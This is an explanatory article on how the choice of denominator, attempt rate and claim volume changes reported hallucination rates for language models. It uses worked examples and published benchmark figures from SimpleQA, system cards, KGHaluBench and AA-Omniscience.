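# How attempt rates and claim volume distort comparisons of AI hallucination rates

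## What a hallucination rate counts

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods as fact. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

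A hallucination rate is the number of wrong statements a model makes divided by some total. Evaluators disagree about which total to use, and changing it can reverse the ranking of two models.

The word "hallucination" is loosely defined. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes Merriam-Webster's definition, which covers misleading responses as well as false ones. Researchers also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the text given to the model, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the outside world. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. That error is intrinsic because the word was in the prompt. The wrong birthdays are extrinsic, which is the kind that tests of factual recall measure.

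### Closed-book tests and reasoning models

Most of these tests are closed-book, meaning the model has to answer from its own knowledge, without a search engine or documents. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, compared the task to an exam for which a student must memorise everything beforehand. In an open-book test the model can look things up, so a right answer may reflect good searching as much as stored knowledge.

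*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a widely used closed-book test from OpenAI with 4,326 short questions such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). Each question has a single answer that should not change over time, and two people had to arrive at that answer independently. The researchers still estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. They also kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models got it wrong. Because they selected for hard questions, an error rate on SimpleQA is a poor guide to how often a chatbot errs in ordinary use.

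Many of the models now given such tests are reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's developer documentation calls the units of this hidden text reasoning tokens. It also describes a reasoning effort setting that guides how much the model thinks, with values from "none" to "max" depending on the model. A closed-book test allows the chain of thought but removes outside sources. The grader compares the final answer with the reference answer, as it would for any other model.

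### Correct, wrong, not attempted

On SimpleQA, a language model reads each response alongside the reference answer and assigns one of three grades. Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst.

- **Correct**: the response contains the full reference answer and does not contradict it. "Wout Weghorst" passes, and so does a sentence that adds the minutes in which he scored.
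- **Wrong** (the test's own label is "incorrect"): the response contradicts the reference answer in any way. "Virgil van Dijk" is wrong. So is a response that names Weghorst and then adds, with a hedge, that van Dijk may have scored too.
- **Not attempted**: the response does not give the full answer but contradicts nothing. "I don't know" gets this grade, as does advice to look the match up online.

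Researchers disagree about whether hedged wrong answers should count as hallucinations. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that the term should cover only confident errors, because a suitably hedged wrong answer is only a hypothesis for the reader to consider. Under their definition, some responses that SimpleQA grades as wrong would be excluded from the numerator of the hallucination rate.

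Papers also grade incomplete answers differently, so the same response could count as an error in one paper and an abstention in another. One SimpleQA question asks for the day, month and year in which a Carrie Underwood album went Gold, and the answer is October 23, 2018. Read literally, the 2024 definitions would grade a response of only "2018" as "not attempted", because it is incomplete but doesn't contradict the correct answer. The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) uses the same three grades but lists incomplete answers under "incorrect", and reserves "not attempted" for refusals, admissions of ignorance and answers too vague to state a fact.

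Automatic grading seems reliable within one set of definitions. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on two. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) compared automatic grades with human judgements on a random 300 responses from its own experiments and also found two disagreements. Neither check shows how a differently worded grading prompt would change the grades for the same responses.

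### Three error rates from the same counts

Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect answers and n the number of questions not attempted, so the total number of questions is c + i + n. An attempt is a response that commits to an answer, right or wrong, and an abstention is a response that gives none. The five figures below use these counts.

- Accuracy = c/(c+i+n), the share of all questions that the model gets right.
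- Attempt rate = (c+i)/(c+i+n), the share of all questions that it attempts.
- Error rate per question = i/(c+i+n), wrong answers as a share of everything asked.
- Error rate per answer = i/(c+i), wrong answers as a share of attempts.
- Error rate among failed questions = i/(i+n), wrong answers as a share of the questions that the model did not get right, abstentions included.

Published tests differ in which of the three error rates they report, and more than one of the three is called a "hallucination rate". The error rate per question and the error rate per answer differ when a model leaves questions unanswered, and models vary widely in how often they do this. Wei and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku abstained on 75.3% of SimpleQA questions and GPT-4o mini on 0.9%.

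An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Two models take the same 100-question test. Model A gets 20 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 60. Model B gets 55 right and 40 wrong, and abstains on 5.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (c) | 20 | 55 |
| Wrong (i) | 20 | 40 |
| Not attempted (n) | 60 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 20% | 55% |
| Attempt rate | 40% | 95% |
| Error rate per question | 20/100 = 20% | 40/100 = 40% |
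| Error rate per answer | 20/40 = 50% | 40/95 = 42% |
| Error rate among failed questions | 20/80 = 25% | 40/45 = 89% |

B looks worse on two of the error rates and better on one. A random question from the test is twice as likely to get a false answer from B as from A. Among the answers the models gave, though, A's are less trustworthy, because half of them are wrong. The last row leaves out the questions each model got right. A abstained on most of the 80 questions it failed, while B gave wrong answers to nearly all of its 45.

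None of these figures is a mistake. "Which model hallucinates more?" has no answer until someone says which of the three is meant.

B probably has more knowledge than A, as well as a higher attempt rate. It attempts 55 more questions and gets 35 more right, which is 64% of the extra attempts. If A had the same knowledge, it would be abstaining on questions it could get right 64% of the time while answering others with 50% accuracy. That would be a strange way to select questions. No single error rate in the table shows this difference in knowledge.

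A model that never abstains has n = 0, so its error rate among failed questions is 100% whether it misses one question or ninety. A model that abstains on everything has an error rate of 0% both per question and among failed questions, but its error rate per answer is undefined because there are no answers to divide by.

### Recovering an unreported figure

Every attempt is either right or wrong, so

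attempt rate = accuracy + error rate per question.

Any two of the attempt rate, accuracy and error rate per question determine the third. For example, model B attempted 95% of all questions and got 55% of them all right, so it got 40% wrong. Dividing the error rate per question by the attempt rate gives the error rate per answer, and dividing it by (1 − accuracy) gives the error rate among failed questions.

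Many results leave out the figure a reader wants, but it can sometimes be calculated from the others. *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, a documentation page from the public benchmark library Inspect Evals, reports a result for OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano on SimpleQA Verified, a 1,000-question revision of the original test. The model attempted 42.2% of the questions and answered 10.8% of all questions correctly. The results table has no column for wrong answers, but subtraction puts them at 31.4% of all questions. Dividing 31.4 by the 42.2% attempted gives an error rate per answer of 74.4%, which agrees with the page's figure of 25.6% of attempts correct. Dividing it instead by the 89.2% of questions that the model did not get right gives 35.2%. The same run therefore yields a rate of 31%, 74% or 35%, depending on the denominator.

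Other pairs work too. For instance, multiplying the error rate among failed questions by (1 − accuracy) gives the error rate per question. For B that is 0.89 × 0.45, or 40% again.

Subtracting accuracy from the attempt rate gives the error rate only if both figures come from the same run. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that the model o4-mini had 24% accuracy and a 75% error rate on SimpleQA. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues ran the test again for *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) and got 20.6% accuracy, a 97.4% attempt rate and a 76.8% error rate. Subtracting the older accuracy from the newer attempt rate gives about 73%, which matches neither error rate.

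The other problem is that *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has a fourth grade, "partially correct", for answers such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8. Attempt rate minus accuracy then includes partially correct answers as well as wrong ones, so it overstates the errors.

### From answers to claims

This arithmetic works only if each response contains one answer. But a biography or medical explanation may contain dozens of factual statements, some true and some false. Wei and colleagues restricted SimpleQA to short questions for this reason, and they leave open whether a model that does well on short answers also does well on long ones.

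To grade longer text, evaluators split it into claims, each a single checkable statement of fact. Some papers call these "atomic facts". The sentence "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw, moved to Paris in 1891 and won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims. The number of claims in a response is its claim volume.

Errors can be counted per claim or per response, and the two methods can give different results, much as the three error rates did. Suppose one model writes a biography with 10 claims, 1 of them false, and another writes one with 40 claims, 2 of them false. The longer biography has a lower error rate per claim, 5% against 10%, but it contains more falsehoods, 2 against 1. The two are level per response if any response containing a falsehood counts as one error. Kalai and colleagues use this rule in the mathematical part of their 2026 paper, where they remark that responses with several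 vague claims make hallucination hard to define and measure.

A hallucination rate counted per response depends heavily on response length. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, then a response with k claims contains at least one falsehood with probability 1 − 0.98^k. That probability is 18% for 10 claims and 64% for 50, even though the error rate per claim is the same. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since one mistake about a person can produce several false claims, but the chance of at least one falsehood still tends to grow with length.

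Claim volume in long text has some of the same effect as the attempt rate on short questions, because a model can lower its error count by leaving out doubtful claims just as it can by abstaining. An evaluator can count abstentions on a short-answer test because the questions are known, but to count the claims a model left out of a biography, the evaluator first has to decide how much a full answer should have contained.

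## Counting errors over all questions asked

The SimpleQA table in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, reports the error rate per question as the "hallucination rate". A chatbot can give a right answer, a false answer or no answer. The argument for this rate is that only the false answer misleads the user, while an abstention may just mean they have to use a search engine.

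In the announcement of their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues write that "errors are worse than abstentions". They cite OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave, under which admitting uncertainty is better than confidently giving information that may be wrong. They also argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This may even be easier for a small model than for a large one. For example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge has to work out how confident it is. On this view, a model can have very little knowledge and still have a low hallucination rate.

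### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the point with two small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Its predecessor, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%.

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead of the newer model. But over 1,000 such questions, o4-mini would give 20 more right answers and 750 false ones, compared with the newer model's 260. It attempted 51 more questions in every 100 but got only 2 more right, so the extra attempts added far more errors than right answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that scoreboards showing only accuracy reward this kind of guessing.

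The same thing happens with longer answers. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, tested 25 models on randomly chosen entries from Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, businesses, paintings and so on. Each question asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular details, such as a person's occupation, place of birth and children. The instructions tell the model to say that it cannot answer if it doesn't know the subject well enough. Software then sorts the responses into three groups:

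- **Abstained**: the model declined, deflected or admitted that it didn't recognise the subject.
- **Aligned**: the response is similar enough, in meaning and wording, to a reference description of the subject.
- **Hallucinated**: the model answered, but the response falls below that similarity threshold.

Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave aligned responses to 38.80% of the questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%. Llama abstained on 31.20% of the questions and Gemma on only 2.53%. Every response was counted as aligned, a hallucination or an abstention. Since the aligned shares were equal, the 28.67-point gap in abstentions produced an equal gap in hallucinations.

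Robertson and colleagues take the tie to mean that Llama and Gemma have equal breadth of knowledge. This is right only if Llama would have been wrong on every subject it declined. If it declined some that it knew, it knows more than Gemma, and the two models differ in more than how often they abstain. The tie is also less precise than two decimal places suggest, because the software agreed with human judges about 78% of the time on whether a response described the right subject.

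"Aligned" is also a loose standard, meaning only that the response was about roughly the right thing. Both models misstated or left out about half of the requested details in their aligned responses, so 30.00% probably understates how many of Llama's responses contained something false.

### Silence lowers the rate

The main objection to the error rate per question is that a model can lower it by answering fewer questions, without learning anything. The GPT-5 card's SimpleQA table shows a clear case. OpenAI published the first two columns of figures below, and the other two are calculated from them using the arithmetic for recovering unreported figures.

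| Model | Accuracy | Error rate per question | Attempt rate | Error rate per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 95% | 42% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 100% | 46% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 93% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 96% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 48% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 42% | 74% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 99% | 76% |

OpenAI can't have divided by attempts, even though the card describes SimpleQA as a measure of accuracy "for attempted answers". Shares of attempts would add up to 100% for every model, but the card's two figures for gpt-5-thinking-nano add up to 42%.

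The error rate per question was 31% for gpt-5-thinking-nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, and 40% for gpt-5-thinking. Nano's rate was lower only because it left 58% of the questions unanswered. Among the questions each model answered, nano got about 74% wrong and gpt-5-thinking about 42%. Over all questions, nano got one in nine right, while gpt-5-thinking got more than half right.

GPT-4o got 52% of all questions wrong, and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong. Mini's error rate was half as high because it attempted half as many questions. When either model did answer, it had the same 54% chance of being wrong.

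KGHaluBench contains a similar reversal. In their formal definition of the hallucination rate, Robertson and colleagues leave abstentions out of the denominator, which narrows the gap between Llama (43.64%) and Gemma (60.21%). By that measure, GPT-oss-20B (49.56%) does far worse than Kimi-K2 (23.66%). But GPT-oss-20B abstained on 55.93% of the questions and Kimi-K2 on 0.60%. Counted over all questions, their hallucination rates are about 22% and 24%, so GPT-oss-20B moves slightly ahead. It gave an aligned response to about 22% of the questions, and Kimi-K2 to about 76%. Robertson and colleagues warn that abstaining this often can severely limit a model's usefulness. When models decline to answer, they would like them to at least tell the user where to find reliable information.

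OpenAI has itself raised this objection about a competitor's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had extremely low hallucination rates because they abstained so often, on as many as 70% of questions. In a test about real people, OpenAI's o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses as the Claude models, but also more false ones. When asked for a short biography of Sarah Fisher Ames, a nineteenth-century sculptor, Opus 4 replied that it had no reliable information, while o3 wrote a biography that OpenAI presents as correct.

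On SimpleQA, o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. When the Claude models answered, they were therefore about as likely to be wrong as o3, even though they gave far fewer wrong answers in total.

OpenAI took the abstentions as a sign that the Claude models are aware of their own uncertainty, but the equal ratio makes this less clear. If the Claude models knew as much as o3 and abstained where they were least sure, the answers they gave should have been more accurate than o3's. So either they knew less, or they also abstained on many questions they could have answered. At least one abstention was due to privacy rather than uncertainty. Sonnet 4 declined to name the building where a well-known YouTuber got married, which Opus 4 named correctly. In the error rate per question, a refusal like that counts as avoiding an error.

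The results by topic include another reversal. On music questions, Sonnet 4 abstained 81% of the time and got 25% of its answers right, while Opus 4 abstained 62% of the time and got 50% right. Sonnet was therefore wrong on about 14% of all the music questions and Opus on about 19%, so Sonnet had the lower error rate per question even though its answers were half as likely to be right.

### Reading the rate beside accuracy

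This rate should be read alongside accuracy from the same run, because the two together lose no information. Few readers who see nano's 31% error rate next to its 11% accuracy will conclude that it is the more reliable model.

This also explains how OpenAI could criticise Claude's abstentions in August 2025 and praise those of gpt-5-thinking-mini nine days later. That model answered almost as many questions correctly as o4-mini, while the Claude models answered many fewer correctly than o3.

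Reporting both accuracy and error rate makes some comparisons easy. For instance, gpt-5-thinking beats o3 on both, with accuracy one point higher and an error rate six points lower. (Most of the drop in errors matches a rise in abstentions, from none to 5%.) Likewise, gpt-5-thinking-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-nano on both. Where the two figures disagree, the reader can see the tradeoff. Moving from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini loses 2 right answers per 100 questions and avoids 49 wrong ones, which looks worthwhile for almost any use. Moving from gpt-5-thinking to gpt-5-thinking-nano avoids 9 wrong answers but loses 44 right ones, or nearly five for each error avoided. That would make sense only for someone to whom a false answer is very harmful, and the two figures don't measure that harm.

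The accuracy figure also has to be plain accuracy. Robertson and colleagues award up to three points per question for correct details and one point for an abstention. Their accuracy measure, which also adjusts for question difficulty, is 28.89% for Llama and 19.54% for Gemma. Without the points for abstaining, they would score roughly 18% and 19%. Using the published accuracy alongside the hallucination rate would therefore credit Llama twice for the same abstentions.

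So the reply works for anyone who reads the GPT-5 card's table, but less well for people who get the numbers second-hand. Republic World (2025), a news site, summarized the comparison of the two small models by giving o4-mini's "staggering 75% error rate" and gpt-5-thinking-mini's 22% accuracy, which measure different things. It correctly reported that o4-mini was more accurate and that the newer model made far fewer errors, but a reader can't work out from it that the newer model left half the questions unanswered.

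OpenAI has also stopped reporting the pair in some later cards. The baseline safety evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), from March, include no SimpleQA results and no hallucination table. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "response-level hallucination rate", the share of responses with any factual error, in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The hallucination section gives no accuracy or abstention rate. A model could lower its hallucination rate by knowing more, declining more often or writing shorter answers. OpenAI adjusts the health scores in the same card for response length, because longer answers have more chances to earn points, but it describes no such adjustment for hallucinations. It reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which may well be true,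 but the section doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from greater knowledge.

The results table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%, again without accuracy or abstentions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported this as a fall in the model's "hallucination rate". The figure may not concern factual questions, however. OpenAI also describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which tests for misleading claims that a model makes about its own abilities, and says that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe them. The drop from 12.2% to 4.2% is also roughly threefold.

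Within a week, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra, down from 92% for Sol, with both models at maximum reasoning effort. The firm used AA-Omniscience, its own test of factual knowledge, and a different denominator from OpenAI's, so its 51% doesn't contradict OpenAI's 4.2%. It also reported that accuracy rose by 4 points, which shows that Astra didn't lower its hallucination rate by giving up correct answers.

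## Counting errors over the answers given

Someone who already has an answer from a chatbot wants to know how likely that answer is to be wrong, and doesn't much care how many other questions the chatbot declined. The error rate per answer estimates that likelihood, at least for questions like those on the test.

The error rate per question falls when a model answers less, even if it withholds answers at random. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model is no better at deciding when to answer. If it starts with 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones and withholds half of them at random, its error rate per question falls from 60% to about 30%, but its error rate per answer stays at about 60%.

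### SimpleQA's "correct given attempted"

For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues instead report the share of attempts that are right, c/(c+i), which they call "correct given attempted". A score of 40% therefore means an error rate per answer of 60%.

Human annotators wrote the test's questions and screened out easy ones using four model responses, mostly from versions of GPT-4. OpenAI also dropped questions whose supporting sources all came from a single website. As a final check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, and the automatic grader marked 94.4% of those answers correct.

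The published results cover eight models that are now mainly of historical interest. The last column below is calculated from the other three.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Error rate per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 56% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 61% |
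| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | 77% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 79% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 89% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 91% |

GPT-4o mini got more than four times as many questions wrong as Claude 3 Haiku. But when Haiku answered, it was wrong 79% of the time, compared with 91% for GPT-4o mini. Haiku made fewer errors mostly because it gave fewer answers, and neither model is reliable on questions like these. Similarly, the error rates of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o differ by 24 points when counted over all questions, but are about the same when counted over the answers given.

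Recalculating the rate from the counts can catch errors. Wei and colleagues report a "correct given attempted" rate of 38.0% for GPT-4o, which is lower than the 38.2% of all questions it got right. Leaving out abstentions can only raise the share, so 38.0% can't be correct. The figures in that row give 38.6%. For the other seven rows, the recalculated rates match the printed values to within about 0.1 points.

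The choice of denominator also affects a check that Wei and colleagues made on the test. Annotators selected questions that OpenAI's models got wrong, so the test might be unfairly hard for those models. Because Claude's results were also low, Wei and colleagues concluded that the questions are probably hard for leading models in general. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was low partly because it declined 35% of the questions. When it did answer, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4o. The questions may have been easier for Claude, or Sonnet may have skipped the ones it found hardest.

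### Each model picks its own questions

That ambiguity is the main objection to the error rate per answer. The denominator contains only the questions a model attempted, so a model that skips those it finds difficult is scored on easier questions than one that tries everything. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) make the same point about training methods in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, where they note that methods that produce more abstention leave fewer and easier questions to answer.

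Their own experiment shows how large the effect can be. They trained six small models to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions they had been least confident about, and to give their usual answer to the rest. The training data didn't indicate which answers were right, so the models couldn't learn new facts from it. Even so, the error rate per answer of one model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 66.0% to 18.5%. It now attempted only 9% of the questions, so it got about 7 of every 100 questions right.

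Changing the instructions can have a similar effect. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, ran five models on SimpleQA with prompts that encouraged more or less caution. All five had higher "correct given attempted" scores but lower accuracy in the run with the most refusals than in the run with the fewest.

The problem also affects comparisons between recent models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test on Arctic science in which some questions have no correct option and the model should abstain. OpenAI's Astra was right in 54% of the answers it gave, compared with 29% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra abstained on 69% of the questions, including 63% of those that had a correct option, while Sol abstained on 1%. These figures don't show how Sol would have done if it had answered only the third of the questions where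 it was most confident.

### Comparing models at the same attempt rate

Selective prediction, the study of systems that are allowed to decline, offers a way to make that comparison. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a classifier should reject an input. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to networks that classify images. Researchers in this field call the attempt rate "coverage" and the error rate per answer "selective risk". For a language model, the procedure goes like this:

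1. Have the model answer every question, and record a confidence score for each answer.
2. Sort the answers from most to least confident.
3. Keep the top 10% and calculate the error rate among them, then do the same for the top 20%, and so on up to 100%.
4. Plot the error rate against the share of questions answered. This is the risk-coverage curve.
5. Compare the curves of different models at the same share.

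Suppose two models take a ten-question test. Model C answers four questions and gets three right, for an error rate per answer of 25%. Model D answers all ten and gets six right, for an error rate of 40%. C looks more reliable. Sorted from most to least confident, D's answers are right, right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong.

| Share of questions answered | Wrong answers from D | D's error rate per answer |
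|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| 40% | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| 60% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 80% | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| 100% | 4 of 10 | 40% |

At C's attempt rate of 40%, D makes no errors, so the ranking reverses. But this describes D with a filter that hides its less confident answers. A user who sees all ten answers without confidence scores still gets four wrong ones.

The result also depends on how good D's confidence scores are. If they were random, about 40% of its answers would be wrong at every share, and C would keep its lead. Zhang and colleagues give a formula that separates a model's answers from its choice of what to withhold. Let a be the attempt rate and e the error rate when the original model answers everything. Let s be the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. Some methods also retrain the model and so change its answers. Let g be the number of answers this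 corrects minus the number it spoils, divided by the number of attempts. Then

error rate per answer = e/a − g − s(1 − a)/a.

For D at a 40% attempt rate, e = 0.4, a = 0.4 and g = 0. Four of the six withheld answers were wrong, so s = 4/6 and the formula gives an error rate of 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. If D had withheld answers at random, s would be about 0.4 and the error rate would be 1 − 0 − 0.6, or 40%.

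### Where the confidence scores come from

The scores only need to rank the answers by how likely they are to be right. A model can still produce a useful curve even if only 60% of the answers it assigns 95% confidence are right.

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. Wei and colleagues did this on SimpleQA and found that models consistently overstated their confidence, though they were more accurate when they stated higher confidence. A more serious concern is that a model's stated confidence may reflect how hard a question looks in general more than what that particular model knows. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran (2026) examined the confidence judgements of 20 leading models and found that, on factual recall, the judgements mostly followed a single pattern shared by all the models.

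Another option is to use the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. Asaria and colleagues averaged the logarithms of these probabilities for their six models. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 73% to 86% of the time. An outside evaluator can use this method only if the developer makes the probabilities available.

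Agreement across repeated samples gives an estimate of a model's confidence from its text alone. Wei and colleagues asked each SimpleQA question 100 times and recorded how often the most common answer appeared. Accuracy rose with this frequency for every model they tested, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal. However, running the full test 100 times takes 432,600 responses per model. Zhang and colleagues used only ten extra responses per question and grouped them by meaning. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time will still look confident by this measure.

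The choice of signal can matter as much as the choice of model. Geifman and El-Yaniv tried two signals on the ImageNet collection of photographs. With 60% of the images classified, one signal gave an error rate of 10% and the other more than 20%.

### What matched comparisons have found

Zhang and colleagues used this approach to test whether training a model to abstain works better than hiding its least confident answers. They ran three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three closed-book tests of factual recall. One of the training methods, R-Tuning, teaches a model to state after each answer whether it is sure, and "unsure" counts as an abstention. For each R-Tuned model, they set a confidence threshold on the original model so that both attempted the same share of questions.

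The original models had a lower error rate per answer, averaging 23.6% over the nine combinations of model and test when agreement across samples served as the confidence signal, compared with 29.0% after R-Tuning. On the trivia test TriviaQA, both versions of Qwen2.5-7B attempted 48.6% of the questions, and the error rates were 8.5% for the original and 12.2% for the R-Tuned model.

A newer method, TruthRL, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and scores abstentions as zero. It beat the original models at matched attempt rates, by 26.9% to 31.3%. But it was no better than the confidence threshold at choosing which questions to leave unanswered. The original models had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those that the threshold removed. TruthRL's advantage came from giving better answers, which a comparison of error rates alone would not have shown.

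These experiments compare training methods on small models. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, compared 20 models, including several from the leading companies, at the same share of questions answered. The 524 questions tested learning, attention, social reasoning and similar skills, not factual recall. Each model also marked every answer as "keep" or "withdraw" and as "bet" or "no bet".

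When all answers counted, Gemini 3 Flash came first with 95.0% correct and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came sixth with 92.7%. When only the more confident half of each model's answers counted, Sonnet came first with 97.7% and Gemini 3 Flash came eighth with 94.6%. The exact order is uncertain because half the test is 262 answers, so Sonnet's lead over the next model is only about one answer. Two yes-or-no responses also give only four levels of confidence, which leaves many ties. The reversal between Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash is somewhat more reliable, since the gap between them is about eight answers.

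DeepSeek-R1's confidence signal failed. The model was right on 98.6% of the answers it withdrew and 25.3% of those it kept, so keeping its "more confident" half raised its error rate from 15% to 29%. The reversal is so complete that the model may have misunderstood the instructions, but a filter built on its responses would still have selected for errors.

### Why leaderboards rarely do this

A leaderboard usually has one response and one grade for each question. That gives a single point on a graph of accuracy against attempt rate, but plotting a curve requires confidence scores. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) had this problem with GPT-5.4, which could skip questions but gave no confidence scores for the ones it answered. In one setup it attempted 92.3% of the questions and got 70.3% of those right, but there was no way to calculate its accuracy at an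 80% attempt rate.

Scores don't always solve the problem, because a model may use only a few distinct values. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model's error rate stayed between 33.8% and 35.7% wherever the researchers set the threshold, so they could not bring it down to 30%.

When a model replies "I don't know", the evaluator never sees the answer it would otherwise have given, so the model's curve stops at its actual attempt rate. Model C in the example above therefore can't be compared with D at a 60% attempt rate.

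For these reasons, the SimpleQA totals can't show whether Haiku is more reliable than GPT-4o mini. Haiku attempted 24.7% of the questions and got 5.1% of all questions right. If GPT-4o mini gave only the quarter of its answers it was most confident in, that quarter would need to contain 59% of its right answers to tie with Haiku. Random confidence scores would put about 25% of the right answers there, and good scores might well put 59% there.

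In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) wants leaderboards to publish abstention rates and measures of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. With abstention rates, readers could at least tell when two error rates come from very different shares of a test.

Pan and colleagues propose a substitute for the full curve that needs less testing. They run the test once with refusals allowed, then require the model to answer the questions it refused. If it gets most of them wrong, it was refusing the right questions. They use these results to estimate a "Refusal Index", the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong.

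Varying the prompts on SimpleQA changed the index by an average of 0.07 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.49 for "correct given attempted". The 0.07 understates how much the index moved, because it rose for some models and fell for others. The average size of the change, ignoring direction, was about 0.18, still much smaller than 0.49. The method also requires only one extra response for each question the model refused.

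## Counting errors over the questions a model fails

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the error rate among failed questions as its hallucination rate, which excludes right answers. The firm thinks the rate should describe what a model does when it lacks the answer, since accuracy already measures how often it has one.

Jackson and colleagues, who built the firm's test, argue that a model should never make up facts, whereas an attempt that might fail can still be useful in other work, such as coding a new feature. They also see a practical use for a model that can answer few questions but declines the rest, because it can pass those to a search tool. Its gaps in knowledge then do less harm than frequent guessing would.

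### How AA-Omniscience works

The test, AA-Omniscience, came out in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An automated system using OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped those that were ambiguous or depended on one document. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure they were hard. They acknowledge that the wording may favor GPT-5 and related models.

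The test is closed-book. The prompt instructs the model to give only the answer, and to say so clearly if it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Jackson and colleagues describe this as an instruction to answer only when confident, but the prompt sets no confidence threshold.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Partial credit is for answers that are accurate and nearly complete but at the wrong level of detail. The grading prompt includes some fine distinctions:

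- "1.5" is incorrect when the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library.
- "28.1 million" is partially correct when the reference is 28 million, but "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is 100 million.
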